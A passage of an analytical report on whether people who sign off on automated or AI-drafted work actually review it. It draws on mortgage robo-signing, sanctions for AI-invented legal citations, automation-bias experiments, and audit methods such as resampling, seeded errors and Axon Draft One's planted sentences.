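| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

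Students with the assistant did better than unaided students or the AI alone on six of the seven requirements. They beat the AI by only one to three points, and the researchers did not show that this difference was statistically significant. Their lead over unaided students was clearer, averaging 5.3 points, and they spent 26% less time on each requirement. They caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but accepted some.

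The task suited this kind of help because each question had a yes-or-no answer, and a student could confirm a quoted payment date much faster than find it in 55 pages. A dermatology source needs interpretation, whereas a passage from the case file either gives the date or doesn't. The assistant can confirm that a declaration is in the file and that its figures match the complaint, but it still can't confirm that the person who signed it looked at the records.

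Time and a checklist may have mattered more than the AI for catching the worst defects. Unaided students rejected 73% of the filings that should have failed outright and aided students rejected 82%, a difference of one review, since each group had only 11 such reviews. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on these grounds, although six had defects of this kind. The students had more time than the court's attorneys, had an explicit list of questions and knew they were in a study, so comparing them with the court doesn't show how much each of these factors contributed.

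Human review has also succeeded with clinical notes. *For the record* reports that it cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. In separate simulations, editing an AI-drafted note took an average of 4.5 minutes. A clinician who was in the room can check the note against memory, which someone reviewing a stranger's file cannot do.

Adding a person does not always improve the machine's results. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, those with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The physicians with access therefore missed much of the benefit the model could have provided. Reviewers have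 to recognise the machine's right answers as well as its wrong ones, and an organisation that counts only the errors they catch will not notice the good answers they discard.

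## Whether pay, quotas and penalties change how people review

Jeffrey Stephan, a robo-signer at GMAC, testified that no part of his pay depended on how many documents he signed or how many his department processed (*Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan*). The mortgage settlement's ban on volume-based pay would therefore have changed nothing about his job. He also understood that he was following GMAC's policies.

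### Quotas and deadlines

Other servicers did measure speed. Managers at Bank of America told federal investigators that the bank had no quotas, but the HUD Office of Inspector General found hourly standards in employees' performance reviews. The standard for the foreclosure document group was 49 affidavits or 51 mortgage assignments an hour, or about 73 seconds per affidavit. One notary said his target was 75 to 80 documents an hour and his evaluation depended on meeting it.

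These standards seem to have applied mainly to the staff who prepared and notarised documents. Managers signed many of the documents, and they signed very fast even though the excerpts from their reviews contain no quota for signing. One estimated that she signed 100 documents in half an hour or less, or at most 18 seconds each. Another said she spent two to three minutes on each document and up to two hours a day signing, which would be at most 60 documents a day. But the bank's logs show that she signed 8,884 in July 2010, more than 400 per working day. Unless the logs are badly wrong, two hours a day would have given her about 17 seconds for each.

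In March 2008, Wells Fargo gave its signers a turnaround deadline of 24 to 48 hours, even though they had already told senior managers that they could not handle the workload. The email announcing the change gave "attorney feedback" as one reason, so some of the pressure came from the outside law firms waiting for the papers. The HUD Office of Inspector General mentions no bonus for meeting the deadline.

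The signers had little to gain from the misconduct, but they faced a steady supply of documents and a manager who would notice if the pile grew. At Wells Fargo, a few days of real checking created a backlog that senior managers noticed, while signing affidavits unread caused no visible delay. HUD's inspector general, David Montoya, blamed "simple greed" for the misconduct, according to National Mortgage News' *HUD Audits Detail 'Robo' Behavior on FHA Loans*. Greed may explain why the companies did not hire more people, but it is a poor explanation of the signers' behavior.

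A deadline was therefore enough to make reviewers sign off without reading, as long as they faced consequences for lateness but not for skipping the reading. This pressure does not appear in a pay scheme, so anyone checking whether an organisation rushes the people who review its AI output should also ask what happens to a reviewer who falls behind.

### What a check is worth to the signer

A signer who thinks only about personal consequences will check an output if

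cost of checking < chance the output is wrong × chance an error is traced to the signer × penalty

Suppose a check costs $10, 1% of outputs are wrong, 5% of errors are traced to the signer, and the penalty is $1,000. If the check finds every error, it saves the signer 0.01 × 0.05 × $1,000, or 50 cents, on average, which is a twentieth of what it costs. If it finds only half of them, it saves 25 cents.

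An employer has some control over every term:

| Term | Example | What the employer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | $10 | Allow time for it, supply the records, stop penalising slow reviewers |
| Chance of an error | 1% | Improve the system, which also gives the signer less reason to check |
| Chance of tracing it | 5% | Recheck some approved outputs and record who approved them |
| Penalty | $1,000 | Set the discipline for careless approval |

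With the other terms unchanged, the penalty would have to reach $20,000 before checking broke even. Few employees could pay that, and a reviewer who faced it might reject anything doubtful or refuse to sign at all. Tracing half of all errors and doubling the penalty to $2,000 would, in theory, also make checking break even, with much less risk of frightening reviewers.

The burden of checking on the signer also depends on what happens when she falls behind. A salaried signer earns the same wage whether she reads or not, so her employer pays the $10 for her time. At Wells Fargo, falling behind led to an order to stop checking.

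The employer gets most of the benefit of speed. Skipping a $10 check on each of 400 documents a day would have saved GMAC $4,000 and raised the signer's expected penalties by only $200. Many servicers also had to keep paying a loan's investors after the borrower stopped paying, so a faster foreclosure saved them money beyond wages. But if an average error cost a borrower $5,000, a check that caught every error would be worth $50 per document to borrowers as a group, five times its cost.

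People do not always calculate like this. The few Wells Fargo signers who verified the data did so even though nobody would have punished them for skipping it, but they had so few affidavits to sign that being careful took little effort. The inequality shows how much an employer is leaving to conscience, which in this example is $9.50 of every $10.

### Chase after the settlement

In theory, a penalty on the company should reach the managers, who set the deadlines and can change them. JPMorgan Chase is a test case because it was one of the five servicers in the 2012 settlement and later admitted to more improper signing.

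The new case concerned borrowers in Chapter 13 bankruptcy, who can keep their homes while they repay debts under a court-supervised plan. Since December 1, 2011, a mortgage company has had to file a notice with the court at least 21 days before such a borrower's payment changes. In 2015 Chase acknowledged filing more than 50,000 notices that people had signed under penalty of perjury without reviewing them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Trustee Program Reaches $50 Million Settlement with JPMorgan Chase*. The conduct began the day the requirement took effect, about ten weeks before officials announced the national settlement, and continued for 21 months after the announcement, until November 19, 2013.

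The U.S. Trustee Program's *Stipulation for Entry of Order Approving Settlement* (2015) breaks the notices down by whose electronic signature they carried:

| Signature | Notices (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Employees of 4S, an outside company that filed the notices | 26,225 |
| Current bankruptcy staff, in most cases not the person who had reviewed the notice | 20,301 |
| Former Chase employees | 4,380 |
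| Employees who had left the bankruptcy department | 2,285 |

The Chase case differed somewhat from Wells Fargo's. By Chase's account, other employees had compared the data in each notice with its loan records and clicked an "approve" button. The bank's own review found 462 notices with a wrong amount or date, fewer than 1% of the total, and two other groups inside the bank validated the count. Chase said the notices were "substantively correct in the overwhelming majority of cases", in a statement quoted in Consumerist's *Chase Hit With $50 Million Settlement Over Robosigned Mortgage Documents* (2015).

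Chase's explanation does not involve quotas either. Courts require a login to file electronically, and too few reviewers had one, so Chase filed the notices under the names of people who did. According to Chase, the manager of the bankruptcy group knew this, but the manager's superiors did not. An effort to get more logins stalled in 2012. The reviewers could not see the complete form, and Chase believes they did not realise they were verifying a sworn document. Chase's quality checks on filed notices covered the figures on some loans but never the signatures.

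A Michigan couple, David and Lynda Belzak, exposed the practice by objecting to a payment notice from July 2013. The notice listed the wrong payment and bore the signature of someone who no longer worked at Chase. The U.S. Trustee Program, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcy cases, asked the court to order Chase to produce documents. Eleven days later the bank stopped filing payment notices.

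The remedy was worth just over $50 million. About $22.4 million went to some 400 homeowners with inaccurate notices, roughly $56,000 each, mainly because Chase agreed to forgive the full balance of the home-equity loans involved. Another $20.5 million was for late notices and problems with escrow accounts, and $7.5 million went to financial education. The Justice Department's breakdown includes no payment to homeowners whose notices were accurate and on time but signed by the wrong person. Chase also had to make sure that whoever signs a notice has reviewed it, add a second review before filing, and accept an independent reviewer. The bankruptcy court approved the settlement on March 9, 2015 (Bloomberg Law, *Bankruptcy Court Approves JPMorgan Chase Bank, U.S. Trustee Program Settlement*, 2015).

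The national settlement had its own monitor, but the monitor's quarterly tests didn't cover every kind of defect. The Office of Mortgage Settlement Oversight's *Bankruptcy Filings Review for JPMorgan Chase* (2015) reports that the Trustee Program examined more than 10,000 bankruptcy filings by the settling servicers, mostly from 2013. The program found many defects that broke the settlement's standards but fell outside the quarterly tests, which compared certain figures with the servicers' records. A bad filing carried a large penalty but was unlikely to be traced where nobody tested.

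After joining the $25 billion settlement over false signatures, Chase still did not check who was signing in a neighbouring department. One bank's record is not enough to show that penalties on institutions fail. Chase might have filed even more bad notices without the settlement, and its foreclosure affidavits may have improved. Wells Fargo, another party to the settlement, later agreed to pay $81.6 million for a different failure in bankruptcy cases. BankersOnline's *Wells Fargo in $81.6M settlement over notices to bankrupts* reports that the bank missed the deadline for more than 100,000 payment notices between December 2011 and March 2015.

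### Lawyers who file invented cases

Lawyers who sign AI-drafted court papers are a better test of penalties on individuals. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. An invented case cannot provide that basis. A judge can punish a violation, but only as much as needed to deter the lawyer and others from repeating it.

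In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first well-known case of this kind, a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Penalties have varied widely since. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the American entries in a public database of such decisions on October 12, 2026. Of 587 entries involving lawyers, 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. These sums include both fines and opponents' legal fees. About one entry in five recorded a professional sanction. In November 2026 Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations (Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026)).

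The inequality gives a rough idea of whether sums like these are large enough. Suppose a brief cites ten cases and each takes three minutes to look up. At $300 an hour, the check costs $150. Suppose one AI-drafted brief in ten contains an invented case and courts catch half of them. If every lawyer caught had to pay $3,000, the expected penalty would also be $150. But only 27% of the entries record a payment, so the expected penalty falls to about $40.

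On money alone, then, skipping the check could pay. But suspension and lost clients can cost far more than $3,000, so most lawyers probably have good reason to check. Those who don't check may believe their tool never invents cases. If a lawyer puts the chance of an error at zero, a larger fine makes no difference, because the expected fine is still zero. Even specialised tools do invent cases, though. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

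Making the check cheaper may work better than raising the fine. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that compare AI's work with court records. If such a tool cut each lookup to ten seconds, checking ten citations would cost about $8, and even the $40 would be reason enough to check. The tool would not show whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument.

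Opposing lawyers also affect a lawyer's chance of getting caught citing fictional cases. The ABA Journal reports that one court refused to be the "last line of defense" against such cases and said lawyers must check the cases the other side cites. An opposing lawyer can look up a citation in minutes and has a strong reason to, unlike the people who relied on robo-signed affidavits.

Judges often reduce the penalty for lawyers who admit fault. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court imposed $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them, $3,000 each, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, a local lawyer, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility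 anyway. This leniency encourages people to correct the record quickly, but it also reduces the penalty for signing something unread if the signer apologises convincingly.

### What the case counts can show

Rodriguez (2026), a professor of legal writing, observes that the *Mata* sanctions were supposed to deter other lawyers but that federal courts have since seen an alarming rise in fictitious citations. Vaquill counted four American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

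All of these figures come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started in 2025. They do not by themselves show that sanctions fail, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers drafted with AI. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 AI-drafted briefs one year and 100 contain invented cases. If they file 10,000 the next year and 300 contain them, the number of bad briefs has tripled, but the rate has fallen from 10% to 3%, possibly because of sanctions.

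Detection has also changed, because judges and opponents now know what to look for and people send Charlotin cases they have found. His database includes decisions that only warn the lawyer or litigant, and it leaves out fake citations that no court has discussed. Most of the American entries, 885 of 1,492, involve people without lawyers, who have no licence to lose and may never have heard of *Mata*. To find out whether sanctions deter fake citations, a researcher would need to check a random sample of filings, including those that nobody challenged, and compare courts that punish heavily with courts that don't.

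The count is now falling, which is equally hard to interpret. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Cases from earlier quarters are still being added. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, but only 117 of its entries belong to the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI tools. If he is right, lawyers may be checking no more than before, and they have less reason to check because the tools make fewer errors.

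Stanford CIS found that 114 cases involving lawyers came overwhelmingly from solo practices and small firms. A solo lawyer who skips a check keeps the time saved and also pays the fine. Giving the same person both the benefit and the penalty is evidently not enough to guarantee checking. The finding does not show that small firms have a higher rate of bad filings, because nobody knows what share of AI-drafted briefs they produce.

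### Accountability in experiments

Experiments can control for factors that case counts cannot. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students could err by missing a problem the aid failed to report, or by following a wrong instruction without checking the instruments. Some were held accountable for particular parts of their performance. Those accountable for the accuracy of their decisions, or for their overall performance, made fewer errors of both kinds.

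What people are held accountable for therefore matters. Bank of America reviewed staff on how many documents they handled per hour, and its quality checkers looked at whether the stamps were straight, so neither measure gave anyone a reason to compare an affidavit with the loan file.

Professionals may respond less to accountability than students do. In an earlier study with airline pilots, *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. Unlike document reviewers, pilots also have their own lives at stake, so an experimenter's questions may give them little extra reason to be careful.

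Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that accountability leads to more careful thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain it. The audience should be well informed and interested in both accuracy and how they reached the judgement, and they should not know its opinion. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and a reviewer whose manager plainly wants approvals is in that position. A signer who learns about the scrutiny only when a lawyer asks for a deposition has already made the decision, and the easiest response is to defend it.

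The advice to judge people on their method may not hold for complex tasks. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) later found that holding people accountable for their process produced better judgements than holding them accountable for the outcome in simple tasks, where people could weigh each piece of evidence separately, but not in more complex ones. Asking a reviewer to explain each step might therefore help more with a form that has a dozen fixed requirements than with a long narrative. The study used judgement tasks without an AI system, so the parallel is loose.

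In a visual search experiment by Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009), larger rewards for finding rare targets made up for people's tendency to miss them. An employer could similarly pay reviewers for each real error they find. Such rewards make people readier to report a problem, so false alarms are likely to rise unless reviewers are also penalized for them.

### Signing at the top of the form

Moving the signature would be a much cheaper way to make people more careful, if it worked. In 2012 Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported that people were more honest if they signed a form before filling it in. Their best-known evidence came from customers reporting their mileage to a car insurance company. Those who signed at the top supposedly reported driving about 10% more than those who signed at the bottom, although a higher figure could raise their premiums.

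In 2020 the same five researchers and two colleagues published new experiments, including a close repetition, with more than 1,200 participants, of one of the original laboratory studies, and found no effect. The next year, outside researchers published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

Even a sound result would have had limited relevance, because those customers were reporting facts they already knew. A reviewer has to check whether someone else's document is right, so an honest reviewer who signs at the top can still miss an error.

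According to Vaquill, one federal appeals court considered making all lawyers certify that they had checked AI-drafted work and decided against it, while another imposed a certification requirement for two years on a firm it had already sanctioned. Certification may make it easier to punish a lawyer who lies about checking. But Stephan signed every affidavit without reading the paragraph in which he swore to what he knew.

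## How an audit can tell real review from nominal review

An employer who wants to reward careful reviewers can't identify them from approvals alone, because a signer who checked 400 documents and one who checked none leave the same 400 signatures. An auditor could instead measure how often reviewers agree with the automated output, how long they spend on each item or what they edit. With more work, the auditor could also review a sample again or plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real outputs. Reviewers can game all of these methods, some much more easily than others.

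### Why 99% agreement is ambiguous

If a reviewer raises no false alarms, the share of outputs she rejects equals the error rate multiplied by her catch rate. An agreement rate of 99% therefore fits very different situations:

| Outputs that are wrong | Catch rate | Agreement rate | Errors approved per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 99% | 0 |
| 2% | 50% | 99% | 100 |
| 10% | 10% | 99% | 900 |

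The top row describes an excellent machine with a perfect reviewer, and the bottom row describes a poor machine whose reviewer misses nine errors in ten. A manager who sees only the 99% agreement rate cannot tell which she has. The trend doesn't help much either, because if agreement rises from 97% to 99%, the machine may have improved or the reviewer may have stopped reading.

Setting a target for the rejection rate makes that rate a worse measure of real review. If managers expect reviewers to reject at least 2% of outputs, someone who reads nothing can meet the target by sending back every fiftieth one with a vague comment.

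Since attentive and inattentive reviewers differ only on the outputs that are wrong, an auditor has to find some of those, or make some.

### Time and edits

Time records can show that a review did not happen. Nobody can read a patient's file in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each denial. But a long time is weak evidence of review, because a reviewer can leave a document open while answering email. A log of opened records has the same limitation. If GMAC had kept one, an auditor could have seen that Jeffrey Stephan was not opening the exhibits to his affidavits, but Stephan could have defeated a log he knew about by clicking on each exhibit without reading it.

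Counting edits is not a reliable way to tell whether someone has reviewed an automated draft. Axon's police-report software, Draft One, can require officers to change 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words in a draft before they submit it. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), moved and deleted words count as changes. An officer with a 400-word draft and a 10% threshold could probably comply by moving one 40-word passage, without checking any facts. An officer whose draft was already accurate would have to make unnecessary changes. Departments can also choose to let officers who fall short submit the report after a warning.

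The content of the edits is more informative than their number. Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes a programme in which a language model compares drafts with the reports that officers submit and summarises what the officers corrected, deleted or added, such as a description of a vehicle. Axon uses the results to improve the product, but a police department could use a similar comparison to see whether its officers correct facts or only wording. If an officer corrects nothing, the auditor has the same problem as with agreement rates, because the officer may have skipped the review or the draft may have been right.

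### Reviewing a sample again

Suppose a reviewer skipped 5% of the items she approved. The chance that a random sample of n items includes none of the skipped ones is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when n is 59. An auditor who examines 59 items therefore has a 95% chance of including at least one skipped item. If the reviewer skipped only 1%, the auditor needs to examine 299 items for the same chance. The required sample hardly depends on the size of the batch when the batch is large, so 59 items test 100,000 approvals about as well as they test 10,000.

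The calculation assumes that the auditor can recognise a lapse, for example from a blank field or a log showing that nobody opened the file. But if the only possible sign is an error in the output, the auditor cannot detect most lapses, because most unread outputs are correct. If 1% of outputs are wrong, only one item in 2,000 is both unread and wrong, and the auditor would have to recheck nearly 6,000 items to have a 95% chance of finding one.

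Laboratories that screen cervical smears have long rescreened some slides to check the first screener's work. Federal rules also cap each screener's workload. *Informatics applied to cytology* describes the standard practice of rescreening 10% of the slides that the first screener called negative, or those considered high-risk. Laboratories can use the results to assess individual screeners, though auditors miss errors too.

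Rescreening can overstate how many abnormal slides screeners catch. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* reports that most American laboratories that use rescreening estimate their catch rate at well above 95%, while large blinded studies put the rate at around 80%. The estimates were too high because the rescreeners also missed abnormal slides. They caught only 30% at the lowest threshold for calling a slide abnormal, and none at higher thresholds.

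This inflates the score. Suppose a batch contains 100 abnormal slides and the first screener finds 80. A second person rescreens all the other slides and finds 30% of the 20 she missed, which is six. The laboratory concludes that there were 86 abnormal slides and that the first screener caught 93% of them, when she actually caught 80%. If the second person had found nothing, the first screener would have scored 100%, so careless audits tend to overrate reviewers.

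Laboratories in Canada and Britain have used another method, in which someone looks quickly at the slides before the full screening. They can then check how many of the abnormal slides found in one look were also found in the other. If the quick look finds 40 abnormal slides and the full screening finds 32 of them, the full screening catches about 80% of abnormal slides. Nobody needs to know the total number to make this estimate. Two people reviewing the same documents separately could test each other this way. The estimate will be too high if both tend to miss the same errors, as the 12 teaching experts did with the video about DNA copying.

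### What seeded errors can measure

An auditor who seeds errors already knows which outputs are wrong, so the share of them that a reviewer finds is a direct estimate of the reviewer's catch rate. A small test leaves a lot of uncertainty, however. If the reviewer catches 2 of 20 seeded errors, her observed rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 32%.

If a reviewer catches 20 of 200 seeded errors, the confidence interval for her catch rate narrows to between 6% and 15%. A reviewer who handles 100 outputs a day, 2% of them seeded with errors, sees 20 seeded errors in two working weeks but takes about five months to see 200.

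Twenty errors are still enough to distinguish a very good reviewer from a very bad one. Someone who catches 18 of 20 has a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99%, well above the very bad reviewer's. An employer can therefore find out within weeks whether people are reading, but ranking them fairly takes much longer.

Auditors can combine a reviewer's agreement rate with the share of planted errors the reviewer catches to estimate how many real errors get through. If a reviewer rejects 1% of the real outputs, all of them rightly, and catches half of the planted errors, then about 2% of the real outputs are wrong and the reviewer is approving about half of those. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

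Seeding also raises the value of a check to the signer. In the earlier example, a check cost $10 and spared the signer an average of 50 cents in penalties. If the employer seeds 2% of items, scores every seeded item, and charges the signer $500 for each miss, an unread item costs the signer an extra $10 on average (0.02 × $500). A check then spares the signer an average of $10.50, slightly more than it costs.

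This assumes that a check always finds the planted error. A conscientious reviewer who catches 80% of planted errors would still lose an average of $2 per item. At 100 items a day, they would lose $200, most of a day's pay at $30 an hour. Fining every miss is a bad scheme in practice, even though the arithmetic works. It would be fairer to set a minimum monthly catch rate and retrain anyone who falls below it.

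The employer also has to make sure that a planted error never takes effect if the reviewer misses it. An affidavit with a false debt planted in it becomes a false statement to a court once it is filed, so a safeguard independent of the reviewer has to block the filing.

### Fake guns and test slides

Airports test baggage screeners with threat image projection, which many countries require. The system adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The weapon isn't in the bag, so a screener who misses the picture lets nothing dangerous through. A screener who reports it learns at once that it was a test. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

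Airports use the system mainly to train and monitor screeners, but it may also help screeners find real weapons by making targets less rare. The same paper describes a benefit from planted targets in search experiments and examines whether it extends to targets that don't resemble the planted ones. This matters for document review too, because an employer can plant only the kinds of mistake it has thought of.

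Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) point out in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that visual artefacts or implausible scenes make some projected images look unrealistic. A screener who learned to spot the projection instead of the weapon could score well and still miss a real gun. Planted errors in documents have the same problem if they all come from one template or one employee.

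An organization that tests its reviewers also has to collect the scores. In a 2016 review, GAO found that airports had not sent all their threat image projection results to the Transportation Security Administration's national database in any of the years it examined, because of incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploads. TSA required airports to report these results and could not fully assess its screeners without them. GAO has since marked its recommendation to fix this as implemented.

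American cytology laboratories also use an open test, the annual proficiency test that federal rules require for people who screen cervical smears. Screeners initially get ten slides and two hours, and need 90% to pass. If each slide counts equally, a screener who gets 80% of slides right in the long run will pass about 38% of the time, while one who gets 95% right will fail about 9% of the time. Because screeners know they are being tested, the test measures how well they do when they concentrate, which may be much better than how they do in routine work.

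### Squirrels in police reports

Police departments can set Axon's Draft One to insert plainly absurd sentences into its drafts. One of Axon's examples is a spy network of highly trained squirrels. An officer can't copy the draft or submit the report until those sentences are gone.

Planting errors about squirrels in a draft report makes officers look at the text, but it is a weak test of review. Someone who skims will notice the squirrels and may still miss a wrong street name or a threat attributed to the wrong person. Finding the squirrels also doesn't require the officer to compare anything with the recording or with memory. The planted errors appear only after officers insert the draft into the report, not in the preview they see first, so an officer could find them by comparing the two versions.

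The setting also doesn't produce a catch rate, because the software won't accept a report until the officer has removed every planted error. The useful figure would be how often officers try to submit a report with a planted error still in it. Axon's guide lists the events that go into the audit trail, such as requesting a draft and signing the acknowledgement, but the list doesn't include these failed attempts.

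Few departments seem to want the option. *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". There seems to be no public count of departments that have switched it on, so this is the best available evidence. Stanley works for the ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes the software, but the admission came from the company selling it.

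Departments have loosened other safeguards too. By default, Draft One does not work for felonies or incidents involving an arrest, but Axon executives said agencies were rapidly removing those limits. Tekendra Parmar's investigation for Mother Jones, covered in Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025), found departments turning off the tools that show which reports AI wrote. According to EFF (2025), Axon told a Colorado police department that a bug had let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread reports at least three times.

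### What the audit trail keeps

When EFF investigated in mid-2025, a department's logs could show that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the officer had changed. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not even produce a list of the reports involved. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months because each ended with a disclosure that staff could search for.

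Axon has since added a usage report covering all of a department's officers and an option, off by default, to keep the original AI draft, according to its 2026 guide. The option saves the draft from before the officer inserted it into the report, without the planted errors or later edits. The audit trail can also show that an officer was refused a draft because of the type of incident, then changed the type and tried again.

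By default, people in a newly created role in Axon's system can't view the video unless an administrator allows it, but they can use the transcript to generate a draft. An officer in such a role could sign for a report without being able to play the recording it came from.

California law requires some of this record. Under section 13663 of the California Penal Code, a report written wholly or partly by AI must include a prominent disclosure of that fact and name the program. The department must keep the first draft and an audit trail identifying the person who used the AI and any footage involved. A California department that leaves Axon's retention setting off and has no other copy of the draft would break this rule. Utah passed a narrower law in 2025 that requires a disclaimer and the officer's certification of accuracy.

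California's rule lets an auditor measure officers' catch rate on real errors. The auditor compares the first draft with the footage, lists the mistakes, and checks which of them are still in the signed report. If 100 drafts contained 40 mistakes and the officers corrected 30, the catch rate would be 75%, with a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 87%. This is much better evidence of real review than officers removing planted errors, such as mentions of squirrels. The comparison is slow because someone has to watch the footage, and the law doesn't require anyone to make it. A defence lawyer who obtains the draft has a reason to do so for a single case.

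### The servicers' own auditors

Mortgage servicers had quality control staff and internal auditors throughout the foreclosure crisis. The Federal Reserve and other regulators found weaknesses in both functions at all 14 servicers they examined. The servicers had conducted few internal audits of foreclosures, and those audits missed the fundamental failures that led to the breakdown. Examiners found no evidence that servicers had audited how their outside contractors signed documents.

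The regulators thought better audits would have prompted servicers to hire and train more staff as foreclosures rose. That may be true of companies whose senior managers didn't know how the signing worked. It is less convincing for Wells Fargo, where one manager said her superiors had told her to stop checking. If so, an audit finding would have gone to people who had already decided against checking.

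### Thirty-four tests and a 5% limit

At each servicer, an internal review group carried out the quarterly tests that the national settlement required. It reported the results to the settlement's monitor, Joseph Smith, who had outside accounting firms retest part of the work. Smith (2016), in *Monitor’s Report Regarding Compliance by Defendants Ocwen Financial Corporation*, lists 34 tests, or metrics, for the servicer Ocwen, 33 of them identical to those for the other servicers. These four bear most directly on signing and its consequences:

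| Metric | Standard for passing | How often Ocwen's group tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreclosure sale in error | Errors in no more than 1% of loans | Quarterly, about 310 loans |
| Affidavit of indebtedness properly prepared | Errors in no more than 5% of loans, plus a yes-or-no question | Quarterly, about 310 loans |
| Integrity of affidavits | Yes or no, from policies and procedures | Yearly |
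| Workforce management | Yes or no, from policies and procedures | Yearly |

Most of the other metrics also had a 5% limit, and a few deadlines had a 10% limit. In a sample of 310 loans, a servicer could have 15 faulty affidavits and pass. Because of sampling error, a servicer with a true error rate of 6% would pass about a quarter of the time. Even a servicer whose true error rate was within the limit could be sending courts one faulty affidavit in 20.

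The metrics also left out some of the settlement's detail. The settlement required enough staff with reasonable time, which was perhaps its most important rule for signers, but the metrics covered workforce management only through a yearly review of policies. An auditor can check a figure in an affidavit against a database much more easily than judge whether the signer had time to read the affidavit.

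A servicer that failed a metric had to get Smith's approval for a correction plan, compensate borrowers who had suffered material harm, and then be tested again. It faced financial penalties only if its errors still exceeded the limit after the correction. By May 2015 no servicer had paid any, according to American Banker. The right to correct problems gives a servicer less reason to hide them, but a first failure then carries little penalty.

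### The whistleblower at Ocwen

Ocwen came under the settlement in 2013, when it bought the loan-servicing business that included GMAC's. In May 2014 an Ocwen employee reported that the company's internal review group was not independent. National Mortgage News' *Mortgage Monitor Launches Investigation of Ocwen* reports that the employee also said the group was not properly randomizing its samples of loan files.

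Smith sent forensic accountants and trial lawyers to interview staff and read documents. He found that the people who picked loans for review were not independent of management, although the court required them to be. "The best you could say about it was it was sloppy," he said in an interview quoted in American Banker's *Ocwen Loan Reviews Faulted by Monitor After Whistleblower Report*.

Ocwen had received good marks for the second half of 2013 based on its own reporting, which an outside auditor had reviewed. An outsider who retests loans that the company selected can confirm that the company graded them correctly, but not that they were typical. The 59-item calculation has the same weakness because it depends on a random sample. If somebody can steer the selection away from bad files, even 5,900 items may contain no lapses.

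Smith decided that he could not rely on part of the group's work for the first quarter of 2014, and hired the accounting firm McGladrey to retest nine metrics that he considered at risk. According to the *Ocwen Second Interim Update* (2015), McGladrey found that Ocwen had failed one metric that the group had reported as passed, on promptly telling borrowers which documents were missing from their loan modification applications. Ocwen passed the other eight, including one that the group had reported as failed, which it passed by a single loan.

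The group's results were therefore mostly right, even though Smith had good reason not to trust them. As with the accurate affidavits that nobody had read, it took an independent check to find this out. Smith (2015) reports in *Ocwen Compliance Update* that testing Ocwen for the first half of 2014 took 82 professionals about 29,137 hours, including 12,379 for McGladrey's retest. Planting a few files with known defects in the group's sample would have tested its graders with much less work, although it would not have revealed who was choosing the loans.

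The metrics also failed to expose Ocwen's backdating of thousands of letters denying loan modifications, which New York's financial regulator disclosed in October 2014. The backdating left borrowers little time to respond. Ocwen called it inadvertent and traced its letter-dating problems to a programming error and poor oversight of the companies that printed and mailed the letters. A tester who compares the date on a letter with a deadline will pass a backdated letter.

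Ocwen replaced the executive in charge of the review group and reorganised its staff, and Smith set up a hotline for employees with concerns. In August 2015 he concluded that the group was now sufficiently independent and competent. His outside firms kept looking and found that members of the group and some contractors had permission to edit the loan records they were testing. The change logs for 2014 and 2015 contained no sign that anyone had done so, and by June 2016 Ocwen had made their access read-only.

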